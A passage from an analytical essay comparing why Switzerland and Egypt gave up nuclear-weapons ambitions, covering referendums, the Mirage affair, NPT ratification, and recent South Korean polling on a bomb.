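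Many people took this as a decision to build the bomb. In August the government said it had decided only to keep studying the question. In October Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly. He may have been trying to reassure Sweden, but the government's later behaviour was just as cautious. In March 1960, a month after France's first test, the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, wanted to invite all three powers to offer Switzerland nuclear weapons for sale, and to propose to France and Sweden that they cooperate with Switzerland on tests. The Federal Council refused and banned such approaches without its permission.

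### What the voters decided

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures. A peace movement founded in May 1958 used this right to propose a ban on making, importing, transporting, storing or using nuclear weapons on Swiss territory. The Social Democrats were divided over the ban, so they launched a milder proposal to require a popular vote on any decision to give the army nuclear weapons. Voters rejected both proposals.

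| Vote | Proposal | Yes | No | Share voting yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1962 | Ban nuclear weapons | 286,895 | 537,138 | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| 26 May 1963 | Require a popular vote before acquiring them | 274,061 | 451,238 | 37.8% | 48.8% |

Voters could accept the arguments for a "no" in either referendum and still hope that Switzerland would never need nuclear weapons. *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (Bolliger 2010) reports that opponents called the ban premature because engineers might soon build small, "clean" nuclear weapons. In 1963 they asked people to trust their politicians, who could act faster than voters and see secret information, according to the companion article, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* (Bolliger 2010). Only men took part, because Swiss women did not get the federal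 vote until 1971. In Sweden, by contrast, a women's federation led the opposition to nuclear weapons.

Swiss voters left the government free to acquire nuclear weapons, and it chose restraint. This rules out the simplest public-opinion explanation, in which the state abstains because the public tells it to. Opponents of nuclear weapons also lacked the influence inside government that Inga Thorsson had in Sweden. Only six members of the lower house supported the ban, the upper house rejected it unanimously, and the Social Democratic leadership recommended a "no" vote.

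Public opinion may still have had an indirect effect. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung über das Volksbegehren für das Entscheidungsrecht* (1962) took the first referendum result as agreement that Switzerland should keep the option of nuclear weapons open. It also warned that scientists and companies were unlikely to take on expensive development work if voters might reject what they produced. Ministers evidently saw a real risk of losing a vote on an actual weapon.

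Opinion also varied greatly by region. In 1962 the ban won 70.7 per cent in Neuchâtel and majorities in Vaud, Geneva and Italian-speaking Ticino, but lost in every German-speaking canton. The next year Basel-Stadt joined the "yes" side with 52.0 per cent, while Appenzell Innerrhoden gave the milder proposal only 8.7 per cent, according to *Volksrecht und Atomwaffen*, a table from the Federal Statistical Office (BFS). An explanation based on Swiss identity has to account for why French- and German-speaking Swiss drew such different conclusions from it.

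### The Mirage affair

The planners did their most serious work after the votes. In November 1963 a secret report concluded that Switzerland could produce a small nuclear force itself. Later that month the planning staff put the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years for uranium weapons, or 2.1 billion over 27 years for plutonium ones. In May 1964 they set a first requirement of fifty aircraft bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons, each at least four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, even though the government had told Parliament two years earlier that only tactical weapons would suit the Swiss army and that such weapons were getting smaller.

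The Mirage, a French fighter, was meant to carry the bombs. In 1961 the government asked for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirages. On 24 April 1964 it asked for over 560 million francs more. On the same day, Annasohn requested 20 million francs over three years to look for uranium in Switzerland, continue work on centrifuges and study weapon design.

Parliament responded to the Mirage request with its first investigation of this kind since the founding of the modern state, and concluded that the government had misled it. It cut the order to 57 aircraft, and both Annasohn and the air force commander left their posts. On 5 June, six weeks after the two requests, the Federal Council answered Annasohn by allowing the general staff one specialist.

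The estimated cost of uranium weapons was not prohibitive, at about 21 million francs a year and less in total than the original price of the Mirages. But the Mirages had just gone over budget by about two-thirds, so ministers had little reason to trust another low estimate from the same department. The affair also embarrassed those who had told voters in 1963 to leave military questions to the authorities. The Social Democrats had argued then that politicians often followed the army's leaders uncritically, and sixteen months later a parliamentary report largely agreed.

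The programme never recovered. In January 1966 the Federal Council gave the lead on nuclear matters to the transport and energy ministry. Nello Celio, who became military minister in 1967, doubted the value of nuclear weapons. The planners wanted a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff, but he allowed only two or three people. By 1968 the planners wanted 400 warheads within fifteen years, at 100 to 175 million francs a year. Celio moved to the finance ministry that July, and in 1969 its officials refused 1.5 million francs for centrifuges.

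Solingen expects this kind of opposition from a finance ministry, and it came well before the American sanctions laws. But no new coalition had taken power, because the same four parties had shared the Swiss government since 1959. The ministry also had a simpler reason to object, having just paid for the Mirages.

### From armed neutrality to solidarity

Ursula Jasper thinks explanations based on danger miss a deeper change in how the Swiss understood their country. She studied the government's public statements on nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1969, along with about sixty pamphlets, articles and reports by private groups. The constitution mentions neutrality without defining it, so both sides of the nuclear debate could appeal to it.

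The bomb's supporters argued that a neutral country had to be able to defend itself alone. The 1958 declaration makes this argument, and the Swiss Federal Council returned to it in July 1961, opening its report on the proposed ban by recalling that the army's task was to maintain independence and neutrality. A committee campaigning against the ban told voters, "Wanting to be neutral means needing to be strong!" The peace movement answered that a neutral country that was also the birthplace of the Red Cross should not seek nuclear weapons, and that acquiring them would violate neutrality and bring Switzerland closer to NATO.

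On Jasper's account, official thinking gradually moved towards the second view, and neutrality came to mean diplomacy and solidarity with other countries rather than armed self-reliance. She follows the change through the government's message on the 1963 test-ban treaty, the defence concept of June 1966, and a speech on the planned NPT by the foreign minister, Willy Spühler, in December 1967. Eventually a bomb no longer fitted what a neutral state was supposed to do. Jasper thinks the Mirage affair also contributed to this change by ending the army's position as the country's unquestioned provider of security.

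Jasper's argument helps explain why no Swiss government revived the project after the scandal faded. It also suits Switzerland better than Hymans's typology does, because seven ministers govern the country and there is no single leader to classify.

It is less convincing about why the programme stalled in 1964. In December 1963 Willi Bretscher, speaking for a parliamentary committee, said that Switzerland could pursue the question of its own nuclear weapons even after joining the test-ban treaty. Under the 1966 defence concept, a further spread of nuclear weapons would still force Switzerland to decide whether to buy them. Funding therefore stopped before the official idea of neutrality had clearly changed.

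Jasper's texts are also public, and a government that dropped a project because of a scandal may well prefer to say it acted on principle. The internal papers that Stussi-Lauterburg cites are mostly about cost, contacts with foreign governments and keeping the option open. Celio, the minister who did most to restrain the planners, thought it would be wrong to sign the NPT without getting something in return. He was treating renunciation as a concession, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a neutral state had no use for the bomb.

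### The fear of a German bomb

Paul explains the same history by the level of danger. Switzerland became interested in nuclear weapons when its position looked insecure after 1945, and lost interest about two decades later when it felt safer. His point about provocation also fits, because a small neutral country could make itself a target by arming, as the peace movement argued in 1962.

The government's private statements support him up to a point, because they made a Swiss bomb depend on what other states did. But Bindschedler's condition, the end of the three-power monopoly, was met when France tested a bomb in 1960. China tested one in 1964, and Switzerland still did nothing. Either the condition was mainly an excuse for waiting, or the government was worried about a different country.

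The most likely candidate is West Germany. Stussi-Lauterburg lists uncertainty about whether it would acquire nuclear weapons among the things that slowed the Swiss programme, and Swiss planners later said that a German bomb, combined with the failure of the NPT, might reopen the question. If West Germany was the main worry, the treaty addressed it directly. Switzerland signed on 27 November 1969 and West Germany signed the next day. The timing is probably the best evidence for the security view, because Switzerland gave up its option just as its neighbour did.

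The level of danger explains the mid-1960s less well. The planners were busiest in 1963 and early 1964, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended and the test-ban treaty had eased tensions, and their work stalled within weeks of the Mirage request. American pressure does not explain this pattern either. Stussi-Lauterburg found signs of American unease from 1961, and the United States was apparently dismayed to learn that the 1963 report was being prepared, but he describes no threat. He suspects that the Swiss work encouraged Washington to seek a nonproliferation treaty, mainly because other countries might have followed Switzerland's example.

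### Seven years between signature and ratification

Switzerland ratified the NPT on 9 March 1977, more than seven years after signing it. Singh and Way end their record of Swiss nuclear work in 1970, which treats the signature as the decision to renounce nuclear weapons. The American sanctions laws of 1976 came too late to have caused a decision made then. If ratification was the real decision, foreign pressure is a much more plausible explanation, because ratification came less than a year after those laws.

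During those years the NPT gave inspectors no right to enter Swiss plants, and the military ministry had a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues. The ministry had created it in April 1969, seven months before the signature, to maintain the knowledge that would make Switzerland a "threshold" country, able to build a weapon if the treaty collapsed. From 1970 to 1972 the committee cost just under 68,000 francs in total, including the pay of two physicists, and it met only 27 times in nearly twenty years. Switzerland was hedging, but the low spending and infrequent meetings suggest that the government was not very serious about it, so the signature is a better date for the end of any real programme.

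Ratification probably had a separate cause, and access to nuclear fuel is a plausible one. The first Swiss nuclear power stations opened between 1969 and 1972 and ran on enriched uranium, which the country had to import. In the mid-1970s exporters tightened their conditions for selling nuclear materials, so staying outside the treaty became riskier for the electricity industry. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and Stussi-Lauterburg says little about why ratification took so long. West Germany's own ratification in 1975 had also removed a reason to wait.

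Even then the committee continued its work. A general staff paper from this period recommended every measure the treaty allowed to keep Switzerland a threshold state. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in 1978, but the Federal Council did not decide until August 1981 to put a secret uranium reserve under international control. A magazine had reported the reserve in 1958, but everyone seems to have forgotten it. The committee had repeatedly discussed how to buy natural uranium, and no member had pointed out that the state already had five and a half tonnes in a powder factory at Wimmis.

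By the mid-1980s the committee's members doubted that their work had a purpose. At the end of 1985 its chairman asked for official confirmation that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold country, but the minister was reluctant to raise the matter. The committee eventually applied for its own dissolution without being forced to, and it was dissolved at the end of 1988. Its members had come to treat the NPT as permanent, which is some evidence that restraint had become normal, though only after nearly two decades in which nothing had tested it.

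### The initiative to join the ban treaty

Swiss voters will soon face a question much like the one they answered in 1962. An alliance that includes the Social Democrats, the Greens and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons wants the constitution to require Switzerland to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Le News reported that the alliance submitted about 135,000 signatures on 23 December 2025. The authorities accepted 105,674 of them.

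Switzerland voted to adopt the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 and already complies with all its prohibitions, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Switzerland*. Joining would therefore change little in practice. Parliament passed a motion in 2018 calling on the government to sign and ratify the treaty, according to the foreign ministry's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, but the government decided against joining in 2018, 2019 and 2024.

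On 1 April 2026, exactly 64 years after the first vote, the government recommended rejecting the initiative without a counter-proposal. The Swiss Federal Council's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026) calls accession purely symbolic and argues that it would hamper cooperation with Switzerland's main security partners, who reject the treaty. The government also objects to losing flexibility, as it did in the 1960s, when it wanted to keep open the option of a Swiss bomb. It no longer seeks that option and is worried instead about relations with countries that rely on nuclear weapons for their defence.

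The Swiss also still disagree about what neutrality means. On 27 September 2026 voters rejected a proposal to write a strict version into the constitution, according to The News International's *Swiss voters reject strict neutrality initiative to preserve NATO cooperation and sanctions* (2026). The proposal would have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland faced an actual or imminent attack. The result leaves room for the kind of cooperation that the government says the ban treaty would damage.

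Polls nevertheless show majority support for the ban treaty. blue News' *Swiss population clearly says yes to nuclear weapons ban* reports about 70 per cent support in a Demoscope survey, including majorities of every party's supporters. The government was due to send Parliament its formal dispatch on the initiative by autumn 2026, and the popular vote is still to come.

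## Egypt: from Nasser's programme to Sadat's ratification in 1981

Unlike Sweden and Switzerland, Egypt gave up the nuclear option with a nuclear-armed enemy on its border. Rublee dates the end of its weapons work to 1973, but Egypt did not ratify the NPT until February 1981. In between, President Anwar Sadat opened the economy to foreign investment, turned from the Soviet Union to the United States and made peace with Israel. These changes may explain why Egypt ratified the NPT, but most of them came too late to explain why the weapons work stopped.

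### Nasser's response to Dimona

Egypt's first reactor, a two-megawatt unit supplied by the Soviet Union, started up at Inshas near Cairo in 1961. It made too little plutonium to matter for weapons, but by then President Gamal Abdel Nasser had a reason to want something larger. On 21 December 1960 the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had announced that Israel was building a reactor at Dimona. He insisted that it was for peaceful purposes, but this did little to reassure Israel's neighbours. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt Nuclear Overview*, Nasser warned in 1961 that if Israel acquired nuclear weapons, "we will secure atomic weapons at any costs".

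Egypt then tried to buy a power reactor. It first insisted on a heavy-water design that ran on natural uranium, the type Swedish planners had also preferred, but talks with the German company Siemens failed. *Egypt's Nuclear Program* (Gregory, 1995) cites the view that such purchases failed because the suppliers wanted to control the plutonium. In late 1965 Egypt decided to buy a 150-megawatt plant for Borg El-Arab, west of Alexandria, officially to desalinate seawater. American and West German companies offered to build it for $50–70 million. Egypt needed Western credit, but Selim's 1982 chapter *Egypt* reports that Western banks refused to lend because political relations were deteriorating.

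Egypt also reportedly asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons in 1965 and China in 1967, and both refused. After the 1967 war with Israel, Nasser wrote to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, reminding him of a promise to share nuclear knowledge with African and Asian countries. Zhou told the Egyptians they would have to do the work themselves. A nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 1970 brought Egypt very little.

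Salah Hedayat, Nasser's science adviser from 1965 to 1970, put forward the most concrete plan for a domestic programme. He proposed a reactor to produce plutonium and a plant to separate it, with his own engineering firm leading the work. Nasser reportedly approved, but he never set up a separate budget for nuclear weapons. Gregory finds no sign that Nasser considered a crash programme like the one then developing Egypt's missiles. At Arab League meetings, Egypt proposed a joint Arab nuclear programme in Egypt, with other members helping to pay. Nasser seems to have wanted a bomb if somebody else would supply it or pay for it, a much weaker commitment than his warning of 1961 implied.

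### Why the weapons work stopped

Rivalry between Nasser and Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer was probably one reason for the weak commitment. Amer commanded the armed forces, and from 1962 he had a power base that let him ignore Nasser's orders. According to Selim, Nasser chaired Egypt's atomic energy agency until December 1963, when Hedayat took over, and supervision passed five months later to a deputy premier close to Nasser and then to Amer.

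A successful weapons programme would therefore have strengthened the one subordinate Nasser could not dismiss. No document shows that Nasser held back for this reason, but the rivalry may explain why Hedayat's plan got so little money even though both men reportedly supported it. Way and Weeks suggest that insecure rulers like nuclear programmes because scientists threaten them less than generals do. This reasoning fits Egypt less well, because a general supervised the scientists there.

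In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt in six days and occupied the Sinai Peninsula. Egypt lost the Sinai's oil and the use of the Suez Canal, and foreign aid fell. The government froze nuclear funding and cancelled the atomic agency's capital projects. Amer lost his command and died that September, which ended the rivalry, but the programme did not recover. After 1967, lack of money was probably the more important obstacle.

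But poverty and defeat do not always end a nuclear programme. Pakistan started its own in 1972, just after losing a war and more than half its population. Gregory points out that Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, personally pushed for the bomb and lobbied oil-rich Arab states to help pay for it, whereas Nasser is not known to have done so.

Walsh (2001), in *Bombs Unbuilt*, also found that a shortage of resources was not enough to explain restraint. He tested 15 hypotheses on 132 nuclear decisions and outcomes in Australia and Egypt. Explanations based on threats, resources or norms failed, while those based on organisational politics and international regimes did much better. These results combine data from two very different countries, but they fit Egypt, where no powerful organisation consistently supported the nuclear programme.

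Israel's nuclear work may also have worried Egyptian leaders less than their speeches suggested. *Missing the mark* (Elbahtimy, 2018) concludes that the Dimona reactor played only a marginal role in Egyptian decisions during the crisis before the 1967 war. *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia* (BESA Center) raises the possibility that the Egyptian army planned to destroy the reactor, but Elbahtimy finds that nuclear concerns were only a minor part of the army's planning.

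Sources give at least three dates for the end of the weapons work. *Nuclear Weapons Program*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives the defeat of 1967. Hedayat said in a 1995 interview that a military programme had continued until Nasser's death in 1970, although he had a reason to present his own project as national policy. Rublee and NTI's *Egypt* give 1973. That date would include a last attempt to finance Hedayat's plan with Libyan money, which failed as relations between Egypt and Libya broke down in the early 1970s.

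All three dates are earlier than Sadat's economic opening of 1974. The deepest cuts came in 1967 under Nasser, whose supporters depended on state industry, protected markets and the army. No outward-looking coalition governed Egypt when the funding stopped, so Solingen's theory does not explain the end of the programme. Solingen could reply that Sadat was already changing course when he expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972, but that was five years after the deepest cuts.

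### Sadat returns to nuclear power

Sadat's new economic policy, *infitah* (opening), encouraged private and foreign investment. It accompanied closer relations with the United States, which began talks with Egypt on nuclear cooperation in 1974. In August 1976 the two governments initialled an agreement that was supposed to lead to the sale of two reactors, with a total capacity of 1,200 megawatts, for about $1.2 billion. Egypt would have had to accept safeguards on the reactors and keep their plutonium outside the country.

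In 1978 the United States passed a law that required buyers of its reactors to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Egypt refused, and its negotiations with the American manufacturer Westinghouse stopped in 1979, according to Multinational Monitor's *Egypt Moves into Nuclear Arena* (1981). Egypt had also approached France, which was reluctant to complete a sale until Egypt ratified the NPT.

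In 1975 Sadat set up a Higher Council for nuclear energy, chaired it himself and ordered officials to speed up the nuclear power programme. Selim thinks Sadat was responding mainly to Israeli hints that Israel might use a nuclear bomb in a future war. He infers from the timing that Egyptian leaders saw the power programme as a possible route to weapons.

That is only an inference, and Egypt had an ordinary reason to want reactors, because its planners expected energy demand to increase tenfold by 2000. But if Selim is right, an outward-looking government revived the nuclear option a year after it opened the economy, although Solingen would expect such a government to see little benefit in it. Selim's reading would also mean that Egypt stopped its weapons work in 1973 without renouncing nuclear weapons.

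### The ratification of 1981

Egypt had signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, but said it would not ratify until Israel joined. Selim writes that leaders in Cairo then spent almost five years weighing the suppliers' demand that they ratify. They feared that ratification would rule out a bomb, but refusing kept them from getting the reactors. They eventually concluded that staying outside the treaty would also deny Egypt the technology and materials that might one day help it restore the balance with Israel.

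Ibrahim Nafie, editor-in-chief of the newspaper *Al-Ahram*, made this argument publicly on 20 February 1981, writing that ratification "will reinforce the nuclear option for Egypt in the future" and that Egypt could withdraw if a credible Israeli threat emerged. Nafie may have been trying to win over sceptical readers, since Selim describes the opposition to ratification as overwhelming. The leader of the Socialist Labour Party told parliament that Egypt had no urgent need for nuclear energy and should ratify only if Israel did. The foreign minister replied that Israel had accepted an Egyptian-sponsored UN resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and he also reminded members that Egypt could withdraw.

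Egypt completed ratification on 22 February and deposited the documents in London four days later, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 February 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (1981). France signed a protocol for two reactors immediately after the ratification. The United States accepted IAEA inspection of all Egypt's nuclear installations in place of American inspection, and signed a cooperation agreement on 29 June. West Germany initialled a deal for two more reactors in September. Egypt planned to have eight reactors by 2000, at a cost of $12–15 billion.

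Egypt's foreign ministry explained its position in a statement that the IAEA published as *Communication Received from Egypt in Connection with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (1981). It said that Egypt was starting to build power reactors and expected "wholehearted assistance and support" from countries with a developed nuclear industry. It also criticised the superpowers for failing to disarm and complained that states without nuclear weapons had no genuine guarantee against nuclear attack.

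In the last paragraph of its statement, the ministry said that ratification served Egypt's supreme national interests, "provided the Treaty succeeds in curbing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", particularly in the Middle East. The NPT's withdrawal clause also refers to a state's "supreme interests", so the ministry may have chosen the phrase to remind other governments that Egypt could withdraw.

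### Did Washington promise to bring Israel in?

Nabil Fahmy, a former foreign minister who worked on Egypt's disarmament policy in the 1990s, recalls a further condition in *Oral History Interview with Nabil Fahmy* (Elbahtimy 2017): when Egypt ratified, "the understanding was the Americans would get the Israelis on board".

Fahmy was speaking 36 years after the event, and he did not become political adviser to the foreign minister, the post from which he reviewed disarmament policy, until 1991. His later frustration may also have led him to remember a hope as a promise. In regional arms-control talks in the early 1990s, Israel would not seriously discuss its nuclear weapons. Around 1995, Fahmy and the foreign minister, Amr Moussa, raised Israel's membership of the NPT with the American defence strategist Richard Perle. As Fahmy recalls it, Perle asked "why in the world should they join NPT",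 since Egypt already had.

Evidence from 1981 supports part of Fahmy's account. In both the parliamentary debate and the foreign ministry's statement, Egyptian officials presented the UN resolution as progress towards a region without nuclear weapons. Mohamed Shaker, then Egypt's ambassador in London, said in 1995 that Egypt had ratified because of that resolution, which Israel had supported, and because it wanted to invest in nuclear power. But the foreign ministry's statement does not mention any American commitment. Egyptian leaders probably expected Washington to press Israel, but Fahmy's recollection alone does not establish that an American official promised to do so.

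### What best explains the ratification

The evidence is strong that Egypt ratified the NPT to get reactors. Both the United States and France had made ratification a condition of supplying them, and deals followed within months. The Egyptian writer Fathi Ali Husayn recalled that parliament had recommended signing whatever agreements Egypt needed to get nuclear equipment, and that joining the NPT was the first step.

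The case that Egypt ratified in exchange for American aid is weaker. Aid increased after Sadat turned to Washington, and again after the 1979 peace treaty, so Egypt was already receiving it before ratification. Sadat may have worried about losing the aid, but the reactor sales explain his decision without assuming any threat to cut it.

The peace treaty made ratification less risky, because Egypt no longer expected to fight Israel. This fits the security view better than anything in the 1967 decision does. But Israel still had nuclear weapons, and Egypt waited almost two years after the peace treaty to ratify.

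Solingen's theory helps explain why the suppliers' offer was so attractive. Sadat's economic policy depended on Western capital and technology, whereas an inward-looking president might have done without the reactors. Egypt's critics of nuclear power also resembled the opposition she expects, because many objected to depending on the West. The theory explains less about the timing. Sadat's coalition had been outward-looking since 1974, but he ratified only after the Americans had tightened their terms and the French had held back their sale.

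There is also little evidence that exporters or bankers influenced the decision. Selim notes that state bodies planned, financed and managed the nuclear programme despite *infitah*. The council that decided nuclear policy included the foreign, defence and electricity ministers and the head of intelligence, but not the finance minister. A government that wanted to shrink the state would have had reason to doubt a plan for eight state-run reactors. But Egypt does fit Solingen's claim that no inward-looking government has fully renounced nuclear weapons. Nasser's government signed the NPT and froze the weapons work, but only Sadat's made a binding commitment.

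Solingen (1995), in *Domestic Aspects of Strategic Postures*, argues that Egyptian leaders could avoid matching Israel's arsenal partly because Israel neither confirmed nor denied having the bomb, which reduced the pressure on Arab governments from their own people to build one. Sadat warned that Egypt could not stand idly by if Israel introduced nuclear weapons, but he and other officials also said that Israel could make them but did not have them. Iraq and Libya, which insisted that Israel did have the bomb, made the most extensive Arab efforts to acquire their own, though their leaders may have insisted on this because they already wanted nuclear weapons. Israel's ambiguity made restraint easier to defend at home, but it does not explain why Sadat wanted to ratify.

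Rublee argues that external and domestic causes together ended the weapons programme, and that Sadat changed Egyptian ideas about how a state could deal with an enemy. He fought a limited war in 1973 and then negotiated, which made a nuclear deterrent less central to his plans. That may help explain why he did not revive Nasser's programme after taking office in 1970.

Persuasion, one of Rublee's three routes to restraint, describes the ratification poorly, because leaders who defend a treaty as a way to preserve the nuclear option still value that option. Social conformity fits better, because Egypt had called early for the NPT and had sponsored UN resolutions for a nuclear-weapon-free Middle East since 1974. In its letter to the United Nations, it presented ratification as fulfilling its obligations under the latest resolution. Campaigning for the zone while refusing to ratify the NPT was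 awkward, but Egypt had tolerated that for six years. The norm probably gave Sadat a respectable way to explain a decision he made mainly to get reactors.

### The bargain after 1981

Egypt did not get the reactors. Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, continued the negotiations at first, but the economy weakened and the 1986 Chernobyl accident made nuclear power less attractive. Gregory concludes that lack of money and political support held Egypt back more than foreign export controls did. A 2001 book of articles by leading Egyptian nuclear scientists described joining the NPT as "the worst blow for the Egyptian nuclear program", according to MEMRI's *Egypt Rethinks Its Nuclear Program*.

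Egypt stayed in the treaty even when the reactors did not arrive, which suggests that it had not ratified only to get them. Continuing American aid and peace with Israel probably help explain why it stayed. INSS's *Egypt's Nuclear Dilemma*, by the Israeli researcher Emily Landau, finds that since 1979 Egypt has been careful not to press the issue of Israel's nuclear weapons so hard that it endangers relations with Israel or the United States.

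Egypt did not always meet its reporting obligations. In 2004 the IAEA began investigating nuclear work that Egypt should have declared, including experiments between 1990 and 2003 that irradiated uranium. Dawn reported in 2005 that Egypt had also left 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound out of its first inventory under safeguards and not provided design information for a plant that could be used in making plutonium. Egypt said its obligations were unclear, particularly for small quantities used in research. The agency called the repeated failures a matter of concern but found no policy of concealment.

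In 2007 and 2008, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Inshas. Egypt suggested that they came from contaminated transport containers, but the IAEA had not identified the source by the time it reported the finding. Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, argued that the agency seemed reluctant to report its findings fully and promptly, which put its credibility at risk. The undeclared work shows that Egypt's ratification did not ensure full openness, but it is not good evidence of a weapons programme, because most of the experiments would have been legal if Egypt had reported them.

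Egypt has been more consistent in its anger over Israel's position. When the NPT's members were deciding in 1995 how long to extend the treaty, Egypt agreed to make it permanent only after they adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of an NPT meeting because a promised conference on creating such a zone had not taken place. Egypt also refuses most new commitments while Israel remains outside the treaty. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, Egypt is not a party to the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, or to the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons.

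These refusals could be a way of keeping options open, but they also give Egypt something to bargain with. Krepon, writing during the 2010 NPT review conference, thought that Egypt's complaints about Israel were partly a distraction from its concern about Iran. He noted that the threat from Israel had not changed, while other countries in the region were trying to acquire the means to build nuclear weapons.

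Egypt is now building its first power reactors, supplied by Russia, at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast. Ezzat (2025), in *Egypt-Russia nuclear cooperation*, reports that workers installed the reactor vessel for the first of four units on 20 November 2025. The project will cost a little under $29 billion, and Russia is lending about 85 per cent of that at 3 per cent interest. Alaa Al-Hadidi, a former Egyptian ambassador to Moscow, told Ezzat that Russia was attractive partly because it would not try to restrict access to know-how or link the project to Egyptian politics.

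Washington can therefore no longer use reactor sales to influence Egypt as it did before 1981. But the safeguards Egypt accepted that year also cover its Russian reactors, and IAEA inspectors attended the vessel ceremony, according to Al Majalla's *Egypt's multipolar balancing act is paying off*. Egypt still has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, although it insists that the NPT gives it the right to build one. A decision to build one would be a more worrying sign than the reactors at El Dabaa.

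## South Korea, Germany and Sweden today: does restraint last when American protection is in doubt?

In Sweden, Switzerland and Egypt, several possible causes of restraint changed within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. South Korea, Germany and present-day Sweden offer a somewhat clearer comparison. American protection has looked less certain since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, while all three countries still depend on trade and still belong to the NPT. Their nuclear policies should change if security explains their restraint, but stay much the same if trade-dependent coalitions or the nonproliferation norm explain it.

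None of the three has lost American protection, so the test is incomplete. Hersman (2026) reports in *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea* that the US defence strategy of January 2026 gave South Korea the main responsibility for deterring North Korea, "with critical but more limited U.S. support". But in October 2025 Washington had repeated its promise to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons if necessary. Sweden joined NATO in 2024 and is better protected on paper than ever. A security theorist can reasonably expect these governments to look for extra protection before they consider nuclear weapons of their own.

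### South Korea: majority support and no programme

The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, has polled South Koreans about nuclear weapons since 2010 and has always found a majority in favour, the smallest being 54.8 per cent in 2018. The institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 people polled in February, a record 80 per cent supported South Korea developing nuclear weapons and 14.3 per cent opposed it.

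Gallup Korea found less support when it interviewed 1,001 adults on 25–27 August. Of these, 65 per cent wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons and 30 per cent did not (The Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). Most supporters of both main parties were in favour, with 78 per cent in the conservative opposition and 60 per cent in the governing Democratic Party. The response rate was 9.5 per cent (김, *우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*, 2026), so those who answered may differ from those who didn't. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the gap between 80 and 65 per cent does not show that support fell during the year.

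Trump had cut back joint military exercises with South Korea shortly before the Gallup poll. Bloomberg, quoted in *Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms* (Goddard, 2026), took the result as a sign of worry about American guarantees. That explanation looks incomplete, because Asan found that support for a South Korean bomb rose even as confidence in American nuclear retaliation grew. The share of respondents who thought the United States would answer a North Korean nuclear attack on the South with nuclear weapons rose from 48.9 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2026. In the Gallup poll, 58 per cent of those who did not think North Korea would start a war still wanted the weapons. Gallup suggests that they see the bomb as a general deterrent, though some may want their country to depend less on others.

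Asan also asked about the bomb again after mentioning a possible cost:

| What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 80.0% | 14.3% |
| It could lead to international sanctions | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| It could weaken American trust and lead US forces to leave | 52.2% | 34.9% |
| It could require nuclear facilities and tests in South Korea | 54.1% | 34.9% |

The possible loss of American troops reduced support by 28 points, compared with 17 for sanctions. Many South Koreans apparently want the bomb more as an addition to the alliance than as a replacement for it. But Asan's questions said only that these consequences "could" happen. In 2023 the Korea Institute for National Unification asked whether nuclear weapons would still be necessary despite such dangers, and support dropped from about 60 per cent to 36–37 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60%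 of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. Either South Koreans have become more willing to accept the dangers since then, or Asan's milder wording makes the dangers sound less serious.

Even the lowest of Asan's figures shows that a majority of South Koreans say they want the bomb, yet the country has no known weapons programme. This is a serious problem for any theory that public opinion decides nuclear policy. It is a harder case than Switzerland, where voters only left their government free to acquire the bomb. Defenders of such a theory can reply that people risk nothing by telling a pollster they want the bomb, and that few vote on the issue. That is probably true, but it would mean that something other than public opinion is restraining the government.

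Solingen and Miller can both explain the gap, because the costs of a bomb would fall on groups a South Korean government cannot easily ignore. Hersman thinks sanctions would be inevitable and would badly disrupt an economy built on exports. She expects South Korea to lose its trade in nuclear power equipment, which would cost it more than $20 billion a year. Sanctions could also interfere with the reactors that supply nearly a third of the country's electricity.

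### Elites who might change their minds

South Koreans with influence over policy are much less supportive of building a bomb than the public. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, surveyed 175 politicians, officials and experts, according to NK News. Victor Cha's analysis of the results, *Breaking Bad*, found that 34 per cent supported a bomb and 13 per cent were unsure, which leaves 53 per cent opposed.

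CSIS finished a second survey at the end of October 2025 and presented it the following June. This time 75 per cent were opposed or unsure, according to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026), so about a quarter were in favour. Support for a bomb seems to have fallen during Trump's first months back in office, although on the security view it should have risen. However, The Star gives no sample size, and if the second survey was about as large as the first, the nine-point difference could be due to chance. The survey also ended before the new American defence strategy and the cuts to joint exercises.

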